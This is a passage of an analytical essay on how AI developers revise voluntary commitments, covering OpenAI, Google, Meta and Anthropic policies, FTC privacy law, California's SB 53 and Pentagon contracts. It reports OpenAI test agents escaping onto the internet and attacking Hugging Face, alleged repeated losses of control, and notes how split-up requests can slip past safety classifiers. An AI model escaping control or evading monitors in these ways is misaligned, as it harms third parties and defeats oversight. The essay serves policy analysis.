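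Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that under its old policy Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't match them. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will raise them if competitors raise theirs, or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund also stress that Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in place. It added regular reports on the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally, which no other leading developer published in a structured way.

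The old promise was also weaker than it looked. In 2023 it had a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival on course to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, while the sentence about not training or deploying dangerous models was at the front. Unlike Balakrishnan, who regretted leaving out "subject to prevailing legislation", Anthropic had included the qualification, but few people noticed it.

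### The reasons the companies gave

OpenAI said it rewrote the policy to make it clearer. Ordinary people around the world were now using its tools and building their own versions of ChatGPT, and Felix said that a principle such as "Don't harm others" was easy to grasp and relevant in many settings. This explanation has some merit. The old ban would have ruled out the cybersecurity tools that OpenAI was planning with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which few people would call warfare. OpenAI had also been unwilling to say whether it would enforce the ban, and The Intercept found signs that US military staff were already using ChatGPT-based tools for paperwork. A company is better off without a rule it doesn't intend to enforce. But the new policy was less clear than the old one about whether military customers could use OpenAI's tools. Felix later added that OpenAI wanted to be able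 to discuss national security work, a respectable reason that the company could have given in January.

Google and Meta put more weight on security. When Google wrote its list in 2018, it promised a "willingness to adapt" as it learned. By 2025, Google argued, AI had grown from a niche research topic to become as pervasive as the mobile phone, and governments and standards bodies had published their own frameworks. Google also said that countries were competing for AI leadership in a more dangerous world, that democracies ought to lead, and that companies sharing their values should help to protect people and support national security. Meta similarly wanted American open models to prevail over Chinese ones. OpenAI makes the argument most forcefully. In its principles for national security partnerships, it argues that democracies "should not be left without these tools" while adversaries use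 them under no comparable limits. It concedes in the same document that powerful AI in the hands of any government risks concentrating power.

This is a strong case for working with democratic armed forces, but a weaker one for dropping the specific commitments Google dropped. The 2018 list already allowed much military work, and OpenAI kept a rule against weapons when it began working with the Pentagon. Google could have narrowed its pledge, for example to cover only weapons that select targets without human control, and explained why. Its announcement doesn't mention this option.

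Anthropic's main argument was that the danger from AI depends on what every leading developer does. It said that if one developer paused to add safeguards while its competitors continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, which "could result in a world that is less safe". The argument also applies to commitments about use. When Google stepped back from military AI after 2018, other contractors took the work.

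Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argues from experience in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), writing that the old design assumed a clear line between safe and dangerous models. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping to make weapons was low. Nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company may spend years unable to show either, and a unilateral pause during that time might look like a false alarm. The old thresholds also gave staff a reason to avoid concluding that a model had crossed one, because the consequences would be so burdensome. Karnofsky wants good policies to be hard to change for bad reasons, but he doesn't think every revision should have to overcome a presumption against change.

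Karnofsky also argues that without the old policy, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to misuse for weapons, because the work needed many departments that all had other priorities. If he is right, a promise can change behaviour for a while even if its author can rewrite it later.

These reasons are the best argued of all, and Williams and Freund largely accept them after an initially negative reaction. They prefer an honest retreat to a commitment that nobody would keep. But they think that if only collective rules can solve the problem, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation, and that it could have kept more unilateral promises that cost little, such as a minimum level of safety staffing.

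Most of this was also foreseeable. Karnofsky helped to develop the original idea in 2023, when its advocates already discussed what to do if rivals rushed ahead, and he says that the poor prospects for regulation weren't a recent development either. Meanwhile, the firm wording had helped persuade eleven other companies to adopt similar frameworks, which lawmakers in California, New York and the EU built on. Keeping the promise would become expensive only later, once a model crossed the relevant threshold. This resembles Kydland and Prescott's time inconsistency, which can arise even when everyone is sincere. Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal, but he accepts that people easily got the impression of a binding promise and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

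### Notice, old text and old data

A quiet revision changes a commitment without notice, explanation or a visible record of the old text. The changes above range from almost quiet revisions to changes with a fairly complete public record. The last column applies only to rules about data.

| Change | Notice | Old text | Data already collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, military ban, January 2024 | A note about readability | Replaced on the policy page | – |
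| Meta, Llama for defence, November 2024 | Public announcement | Still in force for other users | – |
| Google, AI principles, February 2025 | A post that left out the deleted list | 2018 post still online | – |
| LinkedIn, training, 2025 | Varied by country | Tracked by Open Terms Archive | Included existing profiles and posts |
| Anthropic, consumer terms, August 2025 | Email and pop-up window | Tracked by Open Terms Archive | Old chats only if resumed |
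| Anthropic, safety policy, February 2026 | Public post and new version | All versions on its website | – |

OpenAI's change comes closest to a quiet revision. Google's is harder to classify, because the company announced new principles, gave its reasons and left the 2018 post online with a note at the top about "updates". But readers have to compare the two texts to discover what was removed, and a missing clause is much harder to notice than a new one.

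Changes to Anthropic's safety policy are the best documented. Anthropic lists every version since 2023 on one page and supplies a redline, a copy with the changes marked, for several of them. It offers none for version 3.0, the largest revision, which it only calls a "comprehensive rewrite" in the changelog, with a link to an explanation. A redline might not have helped much because so little of the old text survived, and the comparison by Williams and Freund shows the changes better.

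Anthropic was less careful with a smaller change, to the deadline for users to make their choice about training. In mid-September 2025, Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic’s Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, gave the deadline as 28 September. Anthropic's announcement still carries its original date of 28 August but now gives the deadline as 8 October. The company seems to have edited the deadline on the page. The extension favoured users, so no one was likely to complain, but readers today can't tell from the page that the deadline moved.

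Anthropic's terms protected data already collected more than LinkedIn's did. Anthropic applied its new rule to new conversations and to old ones that a user resumed, so conversations that were never reopened stayed under the old terms. This largely solves the problem for people who relied on an earlier promise. However, a user can easily resume an old chat by accident, which brings it under the new terms and a possible five-year retention period. LinkedIn's change covered profiles and posts that many members had written long before, when the company wasn't using them for training in their region.

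Notifying people of a rule change also works only if they have some relationship with the company. A pop-up can reach everyone who uses a chatbot, but a change to the rules on weapons or surveillance most affects the people a customer watches or targets. They have no account with the company and usually no way of knowing which model the customer is using.

### Rules that companies kept or tightened

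Some changes tightened the rules. By October 2025 OpenAI's policy barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions in national security, migration and law enforcement without human review, according to the text preserved with its changelog. The company went further on 20 November 2026. Its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) summarises changes that write its national security principles into the policy and add approval requirements for national security and law enforcement uses. An earlier version of the notice, *We're updating our Usage Policies*, described the changes as still to come, so customers appear to have been warned this time. Over three years OpenAI went from banning military use outright to a rule that barely addressed it, and then to requiring permission. The permission system is more precise than the rule before it, but it depends on who gives the approval and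 whether anyone outside the company can see it.

Anthropic loosened its safety policy but kept two limits in its usage policy, which barred mass surveillance and weapons without human oversight. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports that the Pentagon threatened to cancel a $200 million contract over those limits on the day version 3.0 of the safety policy came out. The company gave up a promise whose burden lay in the future but kept limits that already put a large contract at risk, which is a reason not to treat a developer as simply reliable or unreliable.

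Anthropic kept changing its safety policy, and the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists four more versions by July 2026. In April the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in its governance, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July it narrowed access to fully unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information. The same update required it to disclose every redaction in the public version. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 the company also met a non-binding goal to build an automated system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards, almost three months ahead of the target date.

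Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company had earlier stopped promising to make this kind of pause, and Williams and Freund had thought it unlikely to pause even under the old policy. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the decision and that he might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. The delay is evidence that a developer can behave better than its written commitments require. Investors did not punish the company for it, since the shares rose about 7% when the market opened.

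Anthropic still made this decision alone and can reverse it alone. Version 3.1 of its policy had stated that the company could pause whenever it saw fit, which also leaves it free not to pause. By then, critics had little patience for such discretion. Days before the stock market listing earlier in November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Amodei seems to want something firmer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposes legislation and calls the company's own measures first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time". He proposes, for example, that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, and Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait.

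## The view that promises should stay revisable, with every change made in public

On the first of the six views, a company should make a promise before it knows exactly how the promise will work out, and stay free to rewrite it as it learns. In return, it should publish the old text, the new text and the reasons for the change. Anthropic's trial of a 14-day wait fits this view rather well.

The best argument for keeping promises revisable is that people write early rules before they know what will work. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe a dilemma for governments, which may entrench policies that don't work if they regulate AI too soon and may leave society exposed to serious risks if they wait. Companies have the same problem with their own rules. Anthropic's first safety policy assumed a clear line between safe and dangerous models, and a permanent policy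 would have locked in that wrong guess. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, mention other advantages of voluntary measures, which let companies try different ways of meeting a commitment, aim at something other than minimising their legal risk, and follow one approach in countries with different legal systems.

Permanence may also discourage promises, because a company that can never withdraw a promise has good reason to make a narrow one, or none at all. Eleven companies adopted safety frameworks like Anthropic's, and probably not all of them would have done so if their first drafts had been permanently binding. Nobody can check this directly, because there is no record of the promises that companies decide not to make.

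A promise that its author can rewrite may still have some force if the author loses something by rewriting it. For Schelling, pledging a reputation required both the promise and the outcome to be public, and an open record of changes makes at least the promise public. In the earlier inequality, publicity raises $p$, the chance that someone notices a change and acts on it.

### What makes a change visible

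Making changes in public requires at least a dated copy of every version, kept where readers can find it. Without the old text, readers have to rely on the company's summary, which may leave out the main change, as OpenAI's did in January 2024. A marked-up comparison also helps when a company edits only a few clauses.

Notice matters most when it comes before the change. Users who hear about new terms a month ahead can object, delete their data or leave while the old promise still applies.

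Reasons are harder to judge because a company can justify a new policy at length without mentioning what it dropped, as Google did in 2025. A stricter standard would require a reason for each limit a company removes. Google would then have had to defend dropping its limits on weapons and surveillance, or the omission would have been obvious.

All of this depends on the company's cooperation, so independent tracking is a useful check. A program fetches a page on a schedule, strips out menus and other clutter, stores the text whenever it differs from the last copy, and marks the added or deleted words. Open Terms Archive, the project that tracked the 2025 changes to data terms, works in roughly this way. General web archives also keep old copies, but they may visit a page irregularly, which can leave the date of a change uncertain by days or weeks.

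Tracking has limits. It works only on public pages, so it misses contracts with individual customers and internal rules. Someone also has to read the comparisons, most of which show trivial edits. Wang and colleagues found that companies often take documents off their websites or bury important ones several layers deep. They cite, as a better practice, a page where Anthropic lists its voluntary commitments and the actions it has taken on each. Even a perfect archive wouldn't show that a company had begun to interpret a rule more loosely without changing its wording.

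### When changing a privacy policy breaks US law

Some quiet revisions are illegal in the United States. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers in a way that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes them substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid, and its benefits don't outweigh that harm. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) first applied this law to a changed privacy policy in 2004.

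The company was Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading products. Its website promised not to sell, rent or lend customers' personal information without their explicit consent, and never to pass on information about children under 13. In April 2003, according to the FTC, Gateway began renting customers' names, addresses and phone numbers to marketers, along with the age ranges and gender of their children. In June it rewrote the policy to allow sharing with "reputable companies" and kept renting out information it had collected under the old one. It didn't contact existing customers or point out the change on its site. It stopped renting out the information on 1 July.

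The FTC charged that Gateway's original promises were false, that its failure to announce the change was deceptive because the old policy had promised customers a chance to opt out, and that applying the new policy to old data was unfair. The third charge matters most for use commitments because it treats the retroactive use as a wrong in itself. Howard Beales, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said, "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played." In its explanation of the settlement, the FTC (2004) said that the new practice "directly contradicted the promise made to consumers when the information was collected".

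The final order from the FTC (2004) barred Gateway from sharing anything it had collected on the site before 20 June 2003, the date of the new policy, unless the customer opted in. It also required consent before the company applied any later material change to old data. A company under such an order may revise its promise for the future, but people who relied on the earlier version keep its protection. Anthropic's users similarly kept the earlier protection in 2025 for old chats they didn't resume.

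The penalty was small. Gateway gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals and admitted no wrongdoing. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first breach of Section 5, only for breaking an order afterwards.

In February 2024 the FTC applied the same reasoning to AI. Its staff warned that companies that want training data might be tempted to loosen their privacy policies and hide the change, and that a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" may be unfair or deceptive. They cited Gateway and a 2023 case against a genetic testing company that had retroactively widened the range of third parties it could share customers' data with. They also noted that users attracted by a promise may have no recourse when it changes, because switching services can be difficult. VentureBeat's *The FTC warned about quiet TOS changes for AI training* called the warning late and pointed to a Google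 update from July 2023.

The warning was a staff blog post and never had legal force of its own. Since then the agency has removed at least three other AI posts from Lina Khan's time as chair, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI*. Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts* reports that the agency gave no explanation, so the regulator also changed its own public record quietly. The 2024 warning does not appear to have been removed and was still online in 2026. The FTC can still bring a case like Gateway's, but the post is weak evidence that its present leaders would.

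Another limit of the Gateway rule is that it protects only consumers whose data a company already holds. A company that gives clear notice and changes its terms only for new data probably doesn't violate it. The rule also doesn't help people whom a developer's customer watches with an AI system, because they never gave the developer anything in reliance on its policy.

### California's SB 53

California has gone furthest in turning this view into law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets AI developers write their own safety rules but requires them to publish those rules, follow them and explain changes. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

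The main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or have started to. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework has to describe, among other things, how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what it does then, how it uses outside assessors and what would cause it to update the framework. The law sets several deadlines:

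- The developer reviews the framework at least once a year.
- If it makes a material change, it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.
- It sends the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.
- It reports a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

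The 30-day rule prevents a developer from revising its framework without ever disclosing the change, but it doesn't guarantee advance notice, because the developer can change its practice first and publish the reasons almost a month later. It may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, if it describes what kind of material it removed and why, and keeps the full text for five years.

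A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, and the state's Attorney General enforces the law. The same maximum applies if a developer fails to publish a required document or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. One million dollars is 0.2% of the annual revenue threshold for the main rules, although multiple violations could cost a company more.

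SB 53 does not cover most promises about data or customers. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A promise not to train on people's chats involves none of these. The definition also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", so most arguments about military use fall outside the law.

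One provision comes closer to covering commitments about use. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on using it. Over several releases, this should produce a dated series of restrictions that outsiders can compare. But the duty to justify changes applies only to the framework, so a developer could drop a restriction between two models without explaining why.

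California doesn't appear to have penalised anyone under SB 53 so far. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. The state said the attack didn't meet the law's threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Most categories of reportable incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, because legislators had narrowed some of them to incidents that cause actual harm. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, thinks Newsom should have signed the earlier version.

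California sued OpenAI over the attack in November 2026. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes accusations of deceptive safety claims. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance instead of SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested dangerous models in secure environments under constant oversight, and that it broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give investigators details of all the incidents. These are the state's claims, and the case has barely begun.

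Federal politicians have tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and neither Congress nor the courts seem to have overridden SB 53 since. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes, and in November 2026 Singer and colleagues were still advising California on how to carry out its own. Their advice assumes that government bodies have to verify what companies disclose, and that California needs to get better at evaluating models and collecting reports of serious incidents.

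### How companies kept their promises to the White House

The most systematic evidence on voluntary promises concerns eight commitments that AI companies made to the White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September and Apple in July 2024. They promised, for example, to have people attack their models in search of weaknesses, to protect unreleased models from theft and to report publicly on what their systems can do. The White House created no mechanism to monitor whether the companies kept these promises.

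Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording, and scored all 16 companies on each. They counted only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored every case independently and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest. The average company met 53% of the indicators.

| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
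| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The paper gives Palantir zero for this commitment in some places and full marks in another, so the average is either 17% or 23%. Full marks would raise Palantir's total to 47%. Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%. They did best on marking AI-generated images and audio, averaging 92%, but half of them received those points automatically because they made no models that generate images or audio.

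A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. With one exception, the commitments didn't require companies to publish evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it secures its models. The scores can also be too generous. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. The study also couldn't show whether the commitments changed what companies did.

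All the companies except Apple had published the uses for which their models were inappropriate, which made this one of the most widely met indicators. Listing forbidden uses is easy for a company, and the indicator didn't measure whether anyone enforced the list.

### Notice without a penalty

The White House study supports the demand for more disclosure, because for many promises, outsiders couldn't tell whether the companies had kept them. It gives less support to the idea that disclosure is enough. Publicity raises $p$, but the effect depends on $L$, the promisor's loss, because the two are multiplied. Suppose again that the gain from a new use is 8 and the effort of making the change is 1. If the loss is 5, the promise fails even when everyone is certain to notice, because the effort and the loss add up to only 6.

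Journalists noticed within days when OpenAI changed its ban on military use and when Google changed its list of forbidden applications, but neither company restored its old rule. Publicity had more effect on Flock, because city councils could cancel their contracts with the company. SB 53 requires a developer to publish its justification for a change to its framework, but it gives no comparable power to anyone who rejects that justification.

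Deception law can supply some of the missing penalty. A public promise is evidence, and California is now trying to use OpenAI's assurances against the company. But this also rewards companies for promising less. A company that says it "may" restrict a use, or that it will apply "appropriate" oversight, gives a prosecutor little evidence of deception, and it can publish every revision of that wording without risk.

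## The view that contracts can hold a government customer to limits

Unlike a published policy, a contract normally can't be changed without a second party's agreement. When a developer sells an AI system to a government on condition that it won't be used for certain things, the government is making a promise to the developer. If the government breaks that promise, the developer can object, seek a remedy or withdraw the system. According to the second of the six views, this is enough to hold even a powerful customer to a limit.

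Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, points out in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that contractors routinely restrict how the US government uses their products. When an agency buys commercial software, it starts from the seller's standard terms and has to bargain for broader rights.

### How a contractual limit works

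A contract restricts only the uses its wording covers, and nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose model. Economists call a contract incomplete when it leaves some cases unaddressed, and its effect depends heavily on who decides those cases. If a term is vague, the system's operator usually acts on its own interpretation, and any dispute comes afterward.

The parties can agree on a procedure for hard cases, but someone has to run it. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the US Department of War, says the company told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call it in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Michael took this as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes it as an offer to allow exceptions, and the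 judge found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any control beyond its usage policy. Both descriptions are understandable, because allowing exceptions makes a rigid limit more flexible, but commanders would not want to phone a supplier during an operation.

To enforce a limit, someone also has to notice a breach. A supplier can often see what customers do with software it runs itself, but may see nothing once it hands over a model for use on a classified network.

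A supplier's remedies depend on the type of contract. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) explains that under a standard federal contract, a supplier in a dispute typically has to keep working and seek compensation later, usually in money. The government can also end the contract for its own convenience. But the Pentagon made its 2025 awards to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI through "other transaction" agreements, a flexible form used for research and prototypes. Under these agreements, a supplier can dispute, terminate or claim compensation only if it negotiated the right to do so. According to Poulson, who reports on military technology, the government also doesn't have to list such agreements in its public spending database.

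The two parties to a contract can change it whenever they both agree, without asking or telling anyone else. This is a serious weakness when the contract's limits are meant to protect other people, such as those the military watches with an AI system. American courts sometimes let outsiders enforce a contract made for their benefit, but they are reluctant to when the government is a party, and people who don't know they are being watched can't sue over it. Singapore's TraceTogether law, by contrast, let a person refuse an order for data if the order breached the law's limits.

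### Anthropic's terms

The Department of War began using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, in March 2025, through other contractors' platforms. Anthropic gave these customers a looser usage policy than the public one. By January 2026 the looser policy allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence, conduct offensive cyber operations and do some kinds of intelligence collection. It always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

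The court called this policy a "purely contractual limit". After supplying the model, Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or read what officials typed into it. Claude Gov included a tool that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the tool could not block anything. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), Dario Amodei told Bloomberg he did not know whether the military had used his company's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren.

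This makes it very unlikely that anyone will notice a breach and act on it (a low $p$). Anthropic could learn of one only from the customer, another contractor or a leak. Even asking questions was risky. An Anthropic executive apparently questioned Claude's use in one operation while talking to a software vendor, and Michael later cited this as a sign of the company's hostility, though Amodei had assured the department that he didn't object to that use. The two sides also disagreed about which military uses the existing policy permitted, as an appeals court noted in an April order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

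The contract did prevent the department from deleting the limits by itself, as a company can edit its own web page. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to replace them with an any-lawful-use clause, which lets a government customer use a system for any purpose the law permits, regardless of the supplier's own policy. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. The department responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, and courts have since disagreed about whether that was legal. The contract therefore made the limits harder to change (a higher $K$), but the department could still use another supplier.

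### What OpenAI's wording allows

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department of War on 27 February 2026 and published parts of it the next day. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The contract permits use for "all lawful purposes", with qualifications. On 2 March, after protests from users and employees, the two sides added wording on surveillance.

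| Published wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| "all lawful purposes" | The government is the first to interpret the law |
| No independent direction of autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Cases in which none of these requires it |
| No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information | Monitoring with some constraint, perhaps a light one |
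| Not "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" (added 2 March) | Information on Americans that turns up in a search aimed at others |
| No "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with bought data (added 2 March) | Possibly, single searches with no named target |

The limit on weapons is the weakest. The main US rule on autonomous weapons is a Department of War directive, as Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* explains, and no statute bans them. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in US Senator Warren's letter to the department (2026). OpenAI's clause thus forbids what the department's own policy already forbids. Similarly, the clause covers high-stakes decisions only if existing rules already require a human to approve them.

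The surveillance wording is better, at least since the amendment. OpenAI's red line concerns "mass" surveillance, but the new clause omits that word, so on its face it also protects individual Americans. It also names commercially acquired data, which matters because the military buys a lot of it. US Special Operations Command, for example, bought location data taken from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, according to a 2020 Motherboard report cited by Just Security.

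Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, thinks this clause goes beyond current law if officials apply it in good faith. In comments quoted in *A Tale of Three Contracts* by the AI blogger thezvi (2026), he also described how a lawyer acting in bad faith could get around it. The contract refers to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), where "surveillance" means intercepting communications, so the lawyer could argue that it doesn't cover analysing purchased records. The lawyer could add that "tracking" implies following someone over time. A search for everyone who had a Samsung phone near a certain street in Tulsa on 2 March would then be neither surveillance nor tracking.

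Carson's first argument seems the weaker of the two, because it would give the words about purchased data little effect, and courts usually try to give every phrase in a contract some effect. His point about single searches is harder to answer, because the published text doesn't define "tracking" or "monitoring", and one broad search of the right database can reveal a great deal.

The word "intentionally" has drawn the most criticism. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, points out that the government has for years described its mass collection of Americans' messages as incidental, because the programmes were supposedly aimed at communications abroad. It calls terms like "intentionally", "deliberate" and "unconstrained" weasel words. Just Security notes that "domestic" can also be narrower than it sounds, since the government doesn't count certain programmes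 as domestic if they don't target Americans. Tillipman suggests defining domestic surveillance to include foreseeable incidental results, or requiring special handling whenever such results appear.

The negotiations are another reason for caution. According to thezvi, who relied partly on private sources, the department would compromise with Anthropic on much of the wording but insisted on being able to analyse large amounts of third-party data on Americans. A few days later it accepted OpenAI's clause on purchased data. The department may read that clause narrowly, or by then it may have objected more to Anthropic than to the limit.

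### Whether a change in the law loosens the limit

OpenAI says its contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the department would have to respect the current standards even if the government later relaxed them. If that is right, the contract is stronger than a statute in one respect, because if Congress loosened FISA, the old version would still bind the military's use of OpenAI's models.

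The published text gives this claim only a little support. It dates one source, the weapons directive of 25 January 2023, and Tillipman accepts that this suggests a fixed version. But the date appears in a sentence about testing weapons before deployment. The sentence limiting their use refers to "Department policy" without a date, and the references to surveillance law are also undated. Wording such as "as in effect on 27 February 2026" would settle the question, and it may be in the unpublished text. Without it, the limit could loosen whenever the law or the department's policy does. In Singapore, Balakrishnan's "subject to prevailing legislation" would have had the same problem.

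### What remains unpublished

OpenAI also says that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), will not use its services. The department "affirmed" this, but the new contract language that OpenAI quotes doesn't mention it. OpenAI's page says that serving those agencies would require "a new agreement", while Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the requirement as "a follow-on modification". A modification to an existing contract may be much easier to sign than a new agreement, and easier to overlook.

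The Intercept sued for the contracts and obtained more than 400 pages. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The amendment also lets OpenAI station engineers in "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run military operations. These engineers might notice misuse, although their job is to help the customer use the system.

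In another document in the release, the Pentagon asks OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft that it rejected. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that a government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI's account may well be correct, but outsiders have little chance of knowing which version was in force if the government's own lawyer couldn't immediately tell.

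Congress did not have the full terms either. On 1 May the department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. In July Warren asked for the complete texts and asked whether OpenAI's wording had changed since 28 February. OpenAI's page shows no amendment after 2 March. A spokesperson said in September that the signed agreement still contained all three red lines, but he listed them without the qualifications in the contract.

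### Whether the supplier can enforce its terms

OpenAI supplements its contract wording with technical controls. It runs the model in the cloud with its own "safety stack", software that monitors requests and can block them. It says that it keeps "full discretion" over this software and can "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines, with security-cleared staff involved. It contrasts this with other developers that relied mainly on usage policies, and the court's findings about Anthropic support the contrast. A classifier can also block a request immediately, while a lawsuit may take years. Tillipman (2026) argues that such controls may limit the government more in practice than the express restrictions Anthropic wanted.

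The contract and the software depend on each other, however. If the department may use the system for all lawful purposes and a classifier blocks a lawful one, the published text doesn't settle whether the permission or the block prevails. Limits are therefore worth writing into the contract even if they only repeat the law, because the supplier can then defend a refusal as something the customer agreed to in advance. They also give the supplier a claim of its own. OpenAI couldn't normally sue over a violation of someone else's constitutional rights, but it could say that the department had broken their agreement.

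But the department's stated policy, set by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth in January 2026, is to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms. Altman told his staff that he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". The safeguards then depend on the government's willingness to tolerate them and on how far ahead OpenAI's models are.

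Software also has trouble detecting a user's purpose. A request to match two sets of location records looks much the same whether the analyst is looking for a foreign spy or a protester in Ohio. The purpose is even harder to detect when the work is split into innocent-looking steps, as the experiments on identifying pseudonymous accounts suggested. OpenAI is more confident about weapons. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need to run the model on the device itself, which its contract rules out by allowing only cloud use. But a weapon with a data link could in principle take its instructions from a data centre, and thezvi reports that Anthropic thought the cloud condition made no difference.

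A supplier's last resort is to end the contract. OpenAI says it could do this if the government broke the terms, though it hasn't published the notice periods or the procedure for disputes. By the time a supplier leaves, the forbidden use has already happened, and leaving also ends all the legitimate work. The supplier may also be unable to leave. Tillipman recounts that Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without its restrictions, and that officials told the Washington Post the government would use its powers to keep the model until it had a replacement.

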